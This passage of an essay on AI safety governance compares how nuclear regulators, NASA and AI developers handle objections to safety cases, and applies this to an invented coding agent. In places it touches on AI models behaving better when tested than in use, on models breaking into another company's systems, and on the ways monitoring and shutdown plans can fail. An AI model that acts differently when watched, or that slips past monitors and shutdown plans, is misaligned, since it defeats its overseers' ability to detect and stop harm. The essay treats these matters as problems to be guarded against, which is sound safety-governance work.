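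NRC staff had relied on the stronger statements, and noticed the gaps and inconsistencies only after issuing an advanced version of their safety evaluation. NuScale had tested various restrictors in steady forward flow, but not in oscillating or reversed flow. According to one section of the application, a computer program had been validated for these conditions, but the section it cited for details described no such validation. A reviewer of an AI safety case could easily miss something similar if the developer changed "the model cannot" to "the model is unlikely to" between drafts. Reviewers should therefore record which claims their conclusions depend on, and recheck those claims in each new version.

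The NRC concluded that NuScale had not shown that the steam generator tubes met the agency's requirements. It certified the design anyway, reasoning that each issue was narrow, did not affect the rest of the review and could wait for a later applicant. That reasoning is easy to accept for the shielding wall but harder for the steam generators, because the NRC itself wrote that damage to several tubes could interfere with emergency cooling of the reactor core. Excluding the steam generator issue is still defensible, since an applicant has to address it before the NRC can license a plant. World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* reports that the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety also favoured approval, and that staff agreed, subject to the exclusions.

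When NuScale drafted an application for its new design, the NRC again listed density wave oscillation among its concerns, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC comments on NuScale’s draft application for SMR design*. This time NuScale was seeking a standard design approval, a staff-level decision. According to Power Magazine, this approval is less final than a certification, so the NRC can reopen even resolved issues at later licensing stages.

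### Two ways to disagree inside the NRC

NRC employees have two formal ways to object to the agency's work, one for before the agency makes its decision and one for after.

An employee can formally refuse to agree to a document while it is still in draft, a process called non-concurrence. Under the NRC's directive (2020), this process is open to the document's author, contributors and reviewers, and to anyone whose formal agreement is required. Other employees can ask a manager to let them use it. The objector normally talks to a supervisor first, then fills in a form giving the reasons for the objection, its possible effect on the agency's mission and a proposed alternative. The supervisor reads the form and can add comments.

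A senior manager above the person who will sign the document oversees the review and appoints a coordinator to run it. The coordinator writes a summary of the objection and agrees the wording with the objector before completing the evaluation. Agreeing the wording takes little effort and makes it harder to close the objection by answering a weaker one. If the objector has asked for a written evaluation, it must be detailed enough for an independent reader to understand the decision.

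Normally, no one can sign the document until the review is finished. In the rare cases that cannot wait, the signer must first consult the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the process. Objectors may still disagree at the end, but they must do any work that follows from the decision. Managers are not allowed to hold them responsible for the delay. The NRC keeps the form as long as it keeps the document, and includes it if the document goes to the commissioners.

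Once the NRC has taken a position, an employee or contractor can challenge it by filing a differing professional opinion. The agency normally appoints a panel of three to review the opinion, including someone from the objector's list of candidates if they supply one (NRC, 2023). Panel members should have no authority over the objector and, as far as possible, should not have helped form the disputed position. They must disregard the objector's qualifications and possible motives.

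The panel reports to the head of an office or region, or a deputy, who makes the decision. Employees can appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners, but contractors cannot. The NRC aims to decide within 135 business days and to settle any appeal within another 77. Officials can act sooner if the objection seems to involve an immediate danger.

Objectors who want to stay unnamed can ask a manager to submit their opinion for them. The NRC sends wholly anonymous objections elsewhere. It reconsiders an issue it has already dealt with only if there is significant new information. An AI company could use the same rule to stop someone from holding up a decision by repeating an answered objection.

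### NASA's formal dissent

At NASA, a formal dissent is a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone thinks is not in the agency's best interests, and it must be important enough to need timely review and a decision by higher management. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) explains that a dissent can rise through successive levels as far as the head of the agency. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) says the purpose covers mission success and the good of a project as well as safety, so a dissenter does not have to claim that anyone's life is in danger.

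NASA's technical authorities are responsible for guiding a dissent through the process. They are specialists in engineering, safety or health whose line of command is separate from the project's. NASA requires staff to document each formal dissent and communicate it to at least two levels of management above the original decision. The managers who kept Thiokol's objection from their superiors before the Challenger launch would clearly have broken a rule like this. Each NASA centre also keeps a list of its dissents, with their status and the highest level each one reached.

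NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* describes an earlier version of the process, in which a representative of each view approved a memorandum about the disagreement before it went up to the next level. Such a memorandum gives the decision-maker a version of the objection that the dissenter accepts, along with the case against it. It also stops either side from presenting only its own account.

Work can sometimes continue despite an unresolved dissent. NASA's project rules call for a disagreement between a project manager and a technical authority to be resolved, where possible, before the project goes ahead. But the manager may proceed "at risk" while more senior people consider the disagreement, and must tell the next level up. This is reasonable for work that engineers can undo, such as ordering a part, but it would offer no protection if the disputed action were the launch itself.

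### The Nimrod Review's recommendations

Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of Nimrod XV230 dealt with a different failure, in which the responsible people did not read the list of open hazards. He recommended that the Ministry of Defence rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of assembling evidence that an aircraft was safe. He also wanted the documents to be succinct, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand, light on paperwork and "home-grown", meaning that the people who operated and maintained the aircraft should help write them. He warned that diagrams of claims and evidence could lead authors to assume their conclusion.

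The ministry adopted part of this. In 2010 it set up the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the teams that run the aircraft, as Haddon-Cave had urged. British military aviation still uses the term "safety case" rather than the new name. It is much harder to find out whether the cases are now shorter and whether people read them.

His principles would have made Hazard H73 harder to overlook, but requiring short documents can also give authors an excuse to leave out awkward objections. ONR's interim acceptances offer one solution. Each is a few pages long and mostly lists unresolved issues.

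### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Who may raise an objection | Who may close it | What is forbidden meanwhile | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British design assessment | The regulators' assessors; the public can send comments to the company | The regulators | Safety-related construction, if a GDA issue is open | Observations, issues, resolution plans and assessment reports, without commercial or security details |
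| NuScale certification | NRC staff; the public could comment on the draft rule | The NRC, using information from a later applicant | Treating the three issues as settled when licensing a plant | The issues and the reasons for excluding them |
| NRC non-concurrence | Employees involved in a draft document | A senior manager above the signer | Signing the document, except in rare cases | The form, if the objector asks and management agrees |
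| NRC differing professional opinion | Most employees and contractors | The head of an office or region, after a panel's report | Nothing by default, since the position is already in force | The case file, if the objector asks and management agrees |
| NASA formal dissent | Any team member | Higher management, up to the head of NASA | Proceeding without telling the next level up, if a technical authority disagrees | No routine publication; each centre keeps a list |

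Under these procedures, whoever wrote the disputed work never decides alone whether the reply is good enough, and the objector usually cannot block a decision indefinitely.

The British system is the most open about objections and gives the regulator the most power over the company. These features support each other because ONR publishes the list, so anyone can check whether construction has started too early, and the company can't quietly drop an issue. The dissent procedures are more private, which may make people more willing to speak but gives outsiders little evidence for judging how well the procedures work.

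### Slow procedures and empty ones

Critics of the NRC's procedures usually complain that they are slow. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommends handling differing professional opinions faster, adding ways to resolve them without escalation, and scaling the response to the safety significance of each objection. The NRC has already introduced a quick route, in which the programme's manager meets with the objector and the decision-maker and tries to settle the matter within ten business days. If they can't agree, the objection goes through the full process.

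It seems right to spend less time on minor objections, as long as the person whose decision is being challenged doesn't decide which ones are minor. The NRC asks objectors to rate the safety significance and urgency of their own objections as high, medium or low. Objectors might exaggerate, but a large gap between their rating and a manager's would be a good reason to ask a third person. British design assessments are slow, although the UK government has reported that ONR took significant action to streamline them.

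A more serious complaint is that managers sometimes follow the procedure without seriously considering the objection. Government Executive (2014) reported figures from the NRC on employees who had submitted formal objections. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before making its decision, and 25% said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. People who lose an argument may feel ignored even when somebody has listened carefully, so the 32% is not a reliable measure of how well managers considered the objections. The reports of abuse are harder to discount, and the NRC's inspector general substantiated several claims that employees had received poor performance reviews after objecting.

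A later study by the NRC's Office of Enforcement, released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), was more cautious. Its data suggested that a perceived risk of reprisal may discourage employees from raising concerns, but did not show that reprisal was widespread. The NRC blacked out the objectors' survey results because so few people were invited to take part that readers might have identified them. The numbers are too small for critics or the agency to say much about how common reprisal is.

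*Stifling Dissent*, by the American watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, looks at dissent channels across US government agencies and finds few public examples of a dissent leading to change or serious reconsideration. It distinguishes channels that only make sure leaders hear an objection from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. The NRC's procedures are of the second kind, which should be more useful for technical disputes, where someone can often check who is right.

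But successful objections may also be the least visible. If an NRC employee objects to a draft, wins a change and then agrees to the document, the official copy doesn't show that anyone objected. The objection form stays in the agency's files, and the public may never see it. The lists kept at NASA's centres would be better evidence, because they should include the dissents that succeeded. An AI company could publish how many objections were made each year and how many changed a decision, without revealing who had objected.

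### What an AI company could copy

An AI developer usually writes the safety case, decides whether it is good enough and runs the system. If it gave itself an interim acceptance, it would also be the only one enforcing the conditions. ONR's conditions work because ONR controls something the company wants and does not profit from selling reactors. The nearest substitute inside a company is someone who can withhold a permission the launch team needs, such as access to live systems, and whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch date. That person would still work for the company, so this protection is much weaker than a regulator.

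The NRC's internal procedures are easier for a company to copy, because they also deal with an organisation judging objections to its own decisions. It could have a manager above the launch lead oversee the reply, get the objector to approve the summary, and attach the full exchange to the documents the board reads. These steps need no new law and little money. The company could also publish its open issues with each release, as ONR does, and later publish a letter explaining how it closed each one.

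An AI company could not copy the regulators' timetables. The twenty-seven weeks for a differing professional opinion are longer than the four months that DeepMind's scheming safety case was meant to cover. The NRC's handling of draft documents is a better model because it has no fixed time limit. The review follows the document's schedule, which the signer is expected to extend when an objection needs more time. An AI company could work the same way in days instead of months, as long as a missed deadline delays the launch and doesn't close the objection.

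Regulators can also isolate a problem more easily in a reactor than in an AI model. The NRC could exclude a shielding wall from its approval because engineers know which other parts of the plant depend on it. When a design changes, ONR reassesses only the parts that the change affects. But when a developer retrains a model, almost any of its behaviour may change, and the developer has no drawing that shows which parts of the old safety case still hold. A ten-year approval would therefore make no sense for a model, and approval with exclusions works best for what surrounds the model, such as its permissions, its monitoring and the teams allowed to use it.

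Some AI systems could not get even ONR's interim acceptance, which requires a credible plan for every remaining issue. A developer that has no idea how to measure whether its model hides bad behaviour cannot offer such a plan, so by ONR's standard it would get no acceptance, however good the rest of its case was.

The objection to the invented coding agent comes with a plan for resolving it, since people are reading 3,000 tasks from the trial. The company could treat it as ONR treats a GDA issue and keep the agent away from other teams until the reading is finished and a third party has judged the result. It could treat the engineer's remark about the monitoring dashboard the same way, because someone can test it now by turning the dashboard on and off. The question of how the agent will behave in teams that have never used it is closer to an assessment finding, because the evidence can't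 exist until those teams start. The company would name who must answer it and at what stage, perhaps after each new team's first 200 tasks.

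## Deciding whether to deploy an AI system while an objection is open

ONR decides what a reactor company may do while an issue is open. An AI developer usually has to decide this for itself, and it can do more than launch or cancel. For the invented coding agent, the choices run from most to least cautious like this:

| Choice | What the company does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends the trial until somebody changes the agent or its safeguards | The harm would be severe and permanent, and nobody knows how to test the objection |
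| Investigate first | Keeps the agent in the trial teams until people have finished reading the 3,000 tasks | A test could settle the matter for much less than the harm might cost |
| Narrow the use | Gives more teams the agent, without permission to change live systems | The danger comes mostly from one permission, task or group of users |
| Release in stages | Adds a few teams at a time and checks the logs before adding more | Problems would show early, and the company could undo them |
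| Deploy with a dated condition | Gives everyone the agent, but ends access on 1 March unless somebody has answered the objection | Little could go wrong before that date, and an answer is likely by then |
| Accept the risk | Gives everyone the agent and records a residual doubt | Little would follow even if the objection were right |

A company can combine these, for example by removing a permission and also adding teams in stages.

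The less cautious choices are easy to set up badly. A staged release, for example, reveals little about rare failures. If the agent wrongly deletes live data once in 100,000 tasks, a first stage of 2,000 tasks has only about a 2% chance of including such a deletion. The company would learn more by also looking for less serious signs of the problem, such as attempted deletions that failed because the agent lacked permission.

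If a condition on deployment has a date, the agent's access should end automatically when that date passes, because the date is only a reminder if the agent keeps running until somebody acts. Extending access should require the same signature as the original decision. Otherwise a busy manager may renew it as routinely as Mulloy waived the launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters. A decision to wait also needs a deadline, because an investigation without one can turn into a cancellation that nobody decided on.

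### Which objections call for which choice

It makes sense to first consider how easily someone can test the objection, and to run any quick check before debating anything else. If nobody can think of a test, waiting will produce no new information, so the company has to choose between stopping the deployment and limiting the harm it could cause.

Severity matters most in combination with reversibility, which covers both whether the company can reverse the deployment and whether it can reverse the harm. A company can switch off an internal agent within minutes, but it cannot restore deleted data that it never backed up. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, cannot even withdraw the model. Staged release suits cases where the company can reverse both the deployment and the harm. Where it can reverse only the deployment, it should first narrow the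 use until the system can no longer cause permanent harm.

An objection that undermines several lines of support at once calls for more caution than its severity alone would. The objection to the coding agent could undermine all the evidence from tests and simulations. If the company released the agent anyway and relied on monitoring, it would depend almost entirely on one safeguard, and the engineer's remark about the dashboard casts doubt on that safeguard too. A restriction that works whatever the agent is inclined to do, such as removing its permission to delete live data, would protect much better.

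The harm from this agent could be severe and partly permanent, the objection weakens several lines of support, and 250 hours of reading would do much to test it. The company should therefore investigate first, and in the meantime keep the agent in the trial teams and remove the dangerous permission.

### OpenAI's decision to wait in August 2026

OpenAI faced a similar choice in the summer of 2026, though about training rather than deployment. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that it had. It did much the same with Astra, a model then in development. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model and was pausing some work on it.

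When OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026, it was dealing with an incident in which its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper describes two delays. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while it strengthened its security and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

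OpenAI held off on the largest run because it wanted more evidence that the model would behave as intended. It did not report finding a fault that made the run unsafe. Smaller runs let it gather some of the evidence at lower risk, though a model may behave differently after more training.

Waiting was expensive. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that experts thought the computing needed to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Other research and product work continued.

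The doubt about Astra proved justified. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, after more evaluations, the company concluded on 1 September that the model did meet its critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later, so the company was willing to move ahead with one model, under stronger safeguards, soon after reporting that its largest run was on hold. Astra's cyber ability does not show whether the largest run would have produced a badly behaved model. By 23 October, the company was writing about resuming frontier training, in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

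The August announcement does not specify how much evidence of alignment would be enough, who would judge it or by when. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI later met its own standard or lowered it. OpenAI was much more specific about urgent alerts. If its monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, without anyone first having to win an argument for pausing.

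### What a month's delay is worth

Suppose it is late December, and some managers at the invented company want to give everyone the agent immediately. Others want to wait about a month, until people have finished reading the tasks and a third party has judged the result.

Some invented figures show what the month might be worth. Serious harm would cost $2 billion, repairing a flaw would cost $10 million, and a month's delay would cost $3 million in lost work. As in the earlier risk calculation, a flawed agent has a 2% chance of causing serious harm in its first year. Leaving a flaw in place therefore costs an expected 0.02 × $2 billion, or $40 million. Repairing it for $10 million saves an expected $30 million, ignoring the small risk that remains after the repair.

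The company then multiplies that saving by the chance of a flaw. In the earlier calculation, that chance was about 24% if a serious attempt to answer the objection had failed, and about 6% if nobody had examined the objection.

| | 24% chance of a flaw | 6% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without investigating | $9.6 million | $2.4 million |
| Expected cost of repairs after investigating | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |
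| Saving before the cost of delay | $7.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Cost of a month's delay | $3 million | $3 million |
| Net result of waiting | $4.2 million gained | $1.2 million lost |

The month's delay is worth its $3 million cost in the first case but not in the second. The break-even point is a 10% chance of a flaw, since 10% of $30 million is $3 million.

The company should examine the objection despite the loss at 6%, because that loss comes from the delay, and the company can read the tasks without delaying deployment. At $100 an hour, 250 hours of reading would cost $25,000.

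The calculation also assumes that investigators would find any flaw. If they would find only half the flaws, the saving at 24% drops to $3.6 million, barely more than the delay costs.

A larger weakness is that the calculation compares waiting with never investigating, when the company could release the agent now and investigate at the same time. If the first-year risk is spread evenly, a 24% chance of a flaw gives an expected loss of 0.24 × $40 million ÷ 12, or $0.8 million, for one month. That is well below $3 million, so on these figures the managers who want to release at once have a reasonable case, provided the company does investigate and is willing to withdraw the agent.

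Their case depends heavily on the 2%, which is a guess. If a flawed agent had a 20% chance of causing serious harm, the same month would cost $8 million in expected harm, and waiting would be cheaper. Harm may also be more likely early on, while teams are still learning what the agent does. Once hundreds of engineers rely on a tool, their managers will need stronger evidence to withdraw it than they would have needed to delay it.

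A dollar estimate of harm also doesn't show who is harmed. If the agent destroyed customers' data, the company might have to pay only $400 million of the $2 billion loss. Leaving a known flaw in place would then cost the company an expected $8 million, less than the $10 million repair, so it would save money by not fixing the flaw. The company should therefore count the whole loss, whoever bears it.

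Finally, an expected loss calculation treats a 2% chance of losing $2 billion as equal to a certain loss of $40 million. That may be acceptable for losses that money can compensate for, if the company could survive paying them. But it is a poor way to decide about deaths or other permanent harm. For those, the company should first set a limit on the risk it will impose, then use the calculation only to choose among options within that limit.

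### Overruling an objection in writing

A decision-maker who releases a system despite an open objection is overruling the objector, and should do so in writing. A minute that says only "concerns were discussed" gives nobody a way to check the decision later. A useful record would contain:

- the objection, in words the objector accepts, and the objector's response to the decision
- whether the decision-maker thinks the objection is wrong, or possibly right but tolerable
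- the option chosen, and why a more cautious one was not worth its cost
- an estimate of the risk, with its assumptions, the name of whoever made it, and who could be harmed
- the safeguards that the decision relies on, with evidence that they work
- the date when permission ends, the findings that would end it sooner, and who can reverse the decision.

The second item matters because the two positions require different evidence. A decision-maker who thinks the objection is wrong needs evidence against it, while one who thinks it may be right needs evidence that the harm would be small or that something would prevent it. Griffin, for example, argued that Discovery's crew could shelter on the space station.

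OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already requires part of this. The company must document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions in which that justification may stop holding. It is best to write these conditions down before release, because nobody has a decision to defend yet.

At the invented company, the head of engineering might write: "I am giving the agent to five more teams on 4 January, although I think the reviewer could be right that it behaves better in tests than at work. The agent cannot delete live data, and people will read the first 200 tasks from each team. Permission ends on 1 February, or at the first forbidden action." The full record would add the risk estimate and the reviewer's response, but a colleague could already check these few lines in February against what happened.

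The person who signs should have the authority to stop the deployment and should not have written the safety case. Someone who is responsible for safety and is not on the launch team should also sign to confirm that the record is accurate, whether or not they agree with the decision. If people outside the company could suffer severe harm, the board should approve the decision before release. One named person should still be answerable for the decision, because members of a committee can each assume that somebody else checked the details.

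A signature means more if the signer faces consequences for it. According to 卜, OpenAI's training guidelines make the senior leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. This accountability may have little effect if the same reviews reward them more for finishing on time.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

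Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence on models that could do severe harm. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision.

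OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. The company also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. But its decision rules do not require anyone to record a member's disagreement with the rest of the group, nor do they require a chief executive who rejects the group's advice to reply in writing. A board committee can demand reports, but the rules do not require anyone to tell it about a disagreement.

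OpenAI's newer guidelines for training give dissent more protection, with a written dissent report and a veto for each senior reviewer. It also says that internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, must have access to the safety case. It is odd for dissent to have more protection before training than before a release that may reach many more people. OpenAI plans to revise its Preparedness Framework, which would be a good opportunity to give dissent the same protection before release.

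Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft a risk report and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses in it. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. They must then promptly share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

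Of the three companies, Anthropic has the clearest rule for getting criticism to the board, but the board receives the criticism after the decision. Anthropic does not require the two executives to answer it, and its policy does not cover what happens if they disagree. The procedure also applies only to risk reports, which do not come out with each new model. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a much more capable model between reports, but it is unclear whether the board would see internal criticism of that analysis.

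Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind follows, requires an "appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before Google externally deploys a model that has reached one of the framework's danger levels. The same applies to high-risk internal uses if the danger comes from misalignment or automated AI research. At the higher levels, the function also reviews a safety case.

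Google does not identify this function, its members or its advisers. The one-paragraph section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" but does not mention dissent or the board. A Substack commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin" and criticises the limited external accountability. Google may well have detailed private rules, but outsiders cannot check whether anyone follows them.

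| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises on deployment | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts and colleagues, sometimes outsiders | Not stated |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Must someone record dissent? | The group's reasoning, yes; an individual's dissent, not stated | Internal feedback accompanies the risk report | Not stated |
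| Must dissent reach the board? | Not stated | Yes, as feedback on a risk report, after the decision | Not stated |

All three companies can consider what their rivals are doing. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, but it must say so publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google may count the weak safeguards on other companies' models when it judges how much risk its own model adds. Anthropic requires the board and the Trust to approve the risk report if this kind of reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

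Anthropic's extra approval is a sensible precaution, because comparing a model with its rivals cannot answer a technical objection. If a model may be recognising its tests, that concern remains even if every competitor's model does the same. The comparison can only be a reason to tolerate the risk, and the developer should record it that way in the written decision.

### Whether one objector should be able to block a release

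Some critics think an advisory role is too weak. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that four groups should all have to approve a risky deployment, and that each should have a "big red button" for emergencies. According to the post, this arrangement would have prevented the Challenger launch, because the engineers could advise but had no veto.

Thiokol had something close to a veto, because Hardy had said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. But Thiokol's managers controlled it, and they gave it up without their engineers' agreement. This suggests that giving a veto to a group may not be enough, and it is the best argument for giving one to the individual who understands the objection. That person may be the only one who understands it, while everyone who can approve the launch may gain from approving it. A veto would also give the launch team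 a strong reason to pay for an investigation. And if the harm would be permanent, a needless delay is easier to recover from than a mistaken launch.

The best argument against a veto is that most objections are not followed by a disaster. In the earlier hypothetical example of 1,000 launches, giving every objector a veto could have blocked 100 launches to prevent three failures. An objection that nobody can test could block a release forever. A veto might also reduce the number of objections, because an engineer with a vague concern may keep quiet if raising it would stop her colleagues' work.

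Competition is another argument against automatic blocks. Early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research.

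Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. It has also promised to delay as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the central principle of the new policy is trust, because Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

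The argument from competition has some force against a promise to stop for as long as an objection stays open, which could be years, but it is weak against a short delay. OpenAI paused training on its latest models for two weeks and still published Astra's system card about two weeks after announcing the pause. The argument hardly applies to an internal tool like the hypothetical coding agent, because delaying it reduces the company's productivity somewhat but doesn't let a competitor take its place in the market.

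False alarms are a more serious problem, but they mostly bear on how long an objector can delay a release. A company could let any reviewer delay a release for one week without permission, while a third party judges whether the objection is serious enough to extend the delay. After that, the decision-maker could overrule the objector in writing. On the invented figures, a week's delay costs about $750,000 and finding a flaw saves $30 million, so these delays would break even if one in 40 exposed a flaw the company would otherwise have missed. To prevent abuse, the company could allow only one delay per objection unless there was significant new evidence.

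A week may be too short if the harm could be fatal or irreversible. In those cases, the company could give a veto to a safety officer whose pay does not depend on the launch, and allow only the board to lift it. The coding agent's reviewer would not have a veto but could take the objection to the safety officer.

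## Checking and updating the register after deployment

Suppose the invented company closes the reviewer's objection in January because people have read 3,000 of the coding agent's tasks and found no forbidden action. In March it replaces version 4 of the model with version 5. Nobody has read any of version 5's tasks, so the evidence that closed the entry does not cover the agent engineers now use. The entry should go back to "not examined", and the old answer should stay in its history.

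Much of the information that could defeat a safety case arrives only after deployment, so a company that wants its case to be indefeasible has to keep reopening entries in the register.

### What should reopen an entry

These events should reopen an entry whether the company had refuted the objection, fixed the problem or accepted a residual doubt.

| Event | Entries to reopen | Example |
|---|---|---|
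| New model version | Those whose answer depends on how the old version behaved | The 3,000 tasks came from version 4 |
| New tools or permissions | Those whose answer depends on something the system could not do | The agent gets permission to restore backups, which also lets it overwrite live data |
| New users or uses | Those the company answered only for a narrower group | The payments team starts using the agent |
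| Incident or near miss | Those about the safeguard that failed or was barely enough | The agent tries to delete live data and fails only because it lacks permission |
| Failed assumption | Those that list the assumption | Engineers stop reading the agent's changes before approving them |
| Expired deadline | The entry with that deadline | Nobody has tested the remark about the monitoring dashboard |

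An incident at another company can also be a reason to revisit an objection. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, any developer that had dismissed an objection about this kind of break-in as far-fetched had reason to reconsider it.

Having software reopen entries automatically is safer than relying on a busy team, which will rarely reopen its own finished work. Each entry already lists a system version and its assumptions, so the software can reopen it when one of them changes. If the change turns out to be irrelevant, somebody can close the entry again in a few minutes and explain why.

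Some answers take many hours to renew. Reading another 3,000 tasks would take 250 hours, so a company that changes its model every two months would need 1,500 hours a year for this one objection. It could read 600 tasks each time instead, but finding no forbidden actions in that sample would only support an upper limit of about one in 200 tasks, compared with one in 1,000 for the larger sample. An answer that depends on a permission takes much less work to maintain. If the agent's permissions prevent it from deleting live data, that restriction still applies when the model changes, provided somebody checks that it still works.

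New model versions are a particular problem for arguments that a model is too weak to do harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that developers are working to add many of the abilities that would undermine such an argument, such as a model's understanding of its own situation, which makes it a more useful product. The reviewers therefore want a safety case to justify how long it will stay valid and to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

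### Withdrawing a dangerous function within a week

A company may answer an objection by promising to monitor the system and withdraw it if something goes wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* illustrates how much such a promise has to cover with the example of a developer that has seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the AI offline. Confidence in each step is the product of two figures, one for how well the evidence supports the step and one for a side claim about that evidence, such as the claim that a test represented real conditions.

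| Step | Time allowed | Evidence | Side claim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack | 1 day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise the safety case | 5 days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Take the AI offline | 1 day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The three results multiply to about 22%. The researchers also assigned 80% to the assumption that no time passes between the steps, which lowers the total to 17%. They made up the figures to illustrate the method, so the total doesn't describe any real developer. They did have reasons to doubt the weaker steps, since new cyberattacks have gone unnoticed for weeks and managers may ignore a shutdown protocol when under pressure to keep a system online.

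Multiplying assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, although the same team and budget may support all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend this method for general use because its results are so low. But this plan needs every step to succeed, so confidence in the whole plan cannot exceed the 48% for detection, even if the steps are related. The calculation is also pessimistic because a team that misses one deadline might make up the time later.

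Refuting the known objections would raise total confidence surprisingly little. It would rise from 17% to 25% if the developer refuted the objection about slow detection, to 20% if it refuted the one about pressure on managers, and to about 28% if it refuted both. The developer would do better to change the plan and take the AI offline as soon as an attack is detected, then revise the safety case afterwards. On the same figures, confidence in the two remaining steps would still be only 27%, but the AI would be offline in two days instead of seven.

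The plan also needs an argument that the harm done in the meantime would be tolerable. In the example, the developer argues that no past attack of a new type caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. This figure excludes harm done before detection, and attacks that use AI may spread faster than earlier ones.

"Deploy and watch" has a deeper difficulty. Developers propose monitoring because they can't foresee every new kind of attack. If they then doubt the monitoring, they have to estimate the risk from the attacks it would miss, which are the ones they couldn't foresee. The researchers suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand harm that nobody predicted. For the coding agent, this could mean keeping backups the agent can't reach.

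A company can at least test its own plan. It can plant a fake forbidden action in the coding agent's logs without warning staff, then time how long they take to notice it and switch the agent off. Ten successes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the plan works at least 74% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it works at least 95% of the time would take 59. A drill also lacks the pressure of a real shutdown, when customers may be waiting and a manager may lose a bonus.

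The researchers tried to estimate how serious that pressure is by having 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts from different fields. Their average estimate was a 67% chance that the objection about developers' incentives against shutdowns would hold up. The estimates were consistent, but copies of one model probably make the same mistakes. The proposed remedy, an independent authority over shutdowns, makes sense whatever the true figure is.

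### Safety cases that people update continuously

Some researchers have developed methods that monitor a running system and prompt people to update its safety case. According to Gohar and colleagues, these methods require someone to specify the triggers in advance and do not handle changes in the system's context. Staff turnover is another obstacle, because people who understood an old objection may have left by the time it matters again.

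*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a separate category, "contextual doubt", for doubts about outside conditions that a developer does not control. Changes in how people use a system can be just as hard to capture in a trigger. Suppose engineers spend six minutes checking each of the coding agent's changes in January but 40 seconds in June, because they have come to trust it. The company has lost much of a safeguard, but triggers tied to changes in the model, its permissions or its users would not fire. The company could measure checking time if it anticipated this problem, and it could look for unanticipated ones by interviewing a few users every quarter about what they now do differently.

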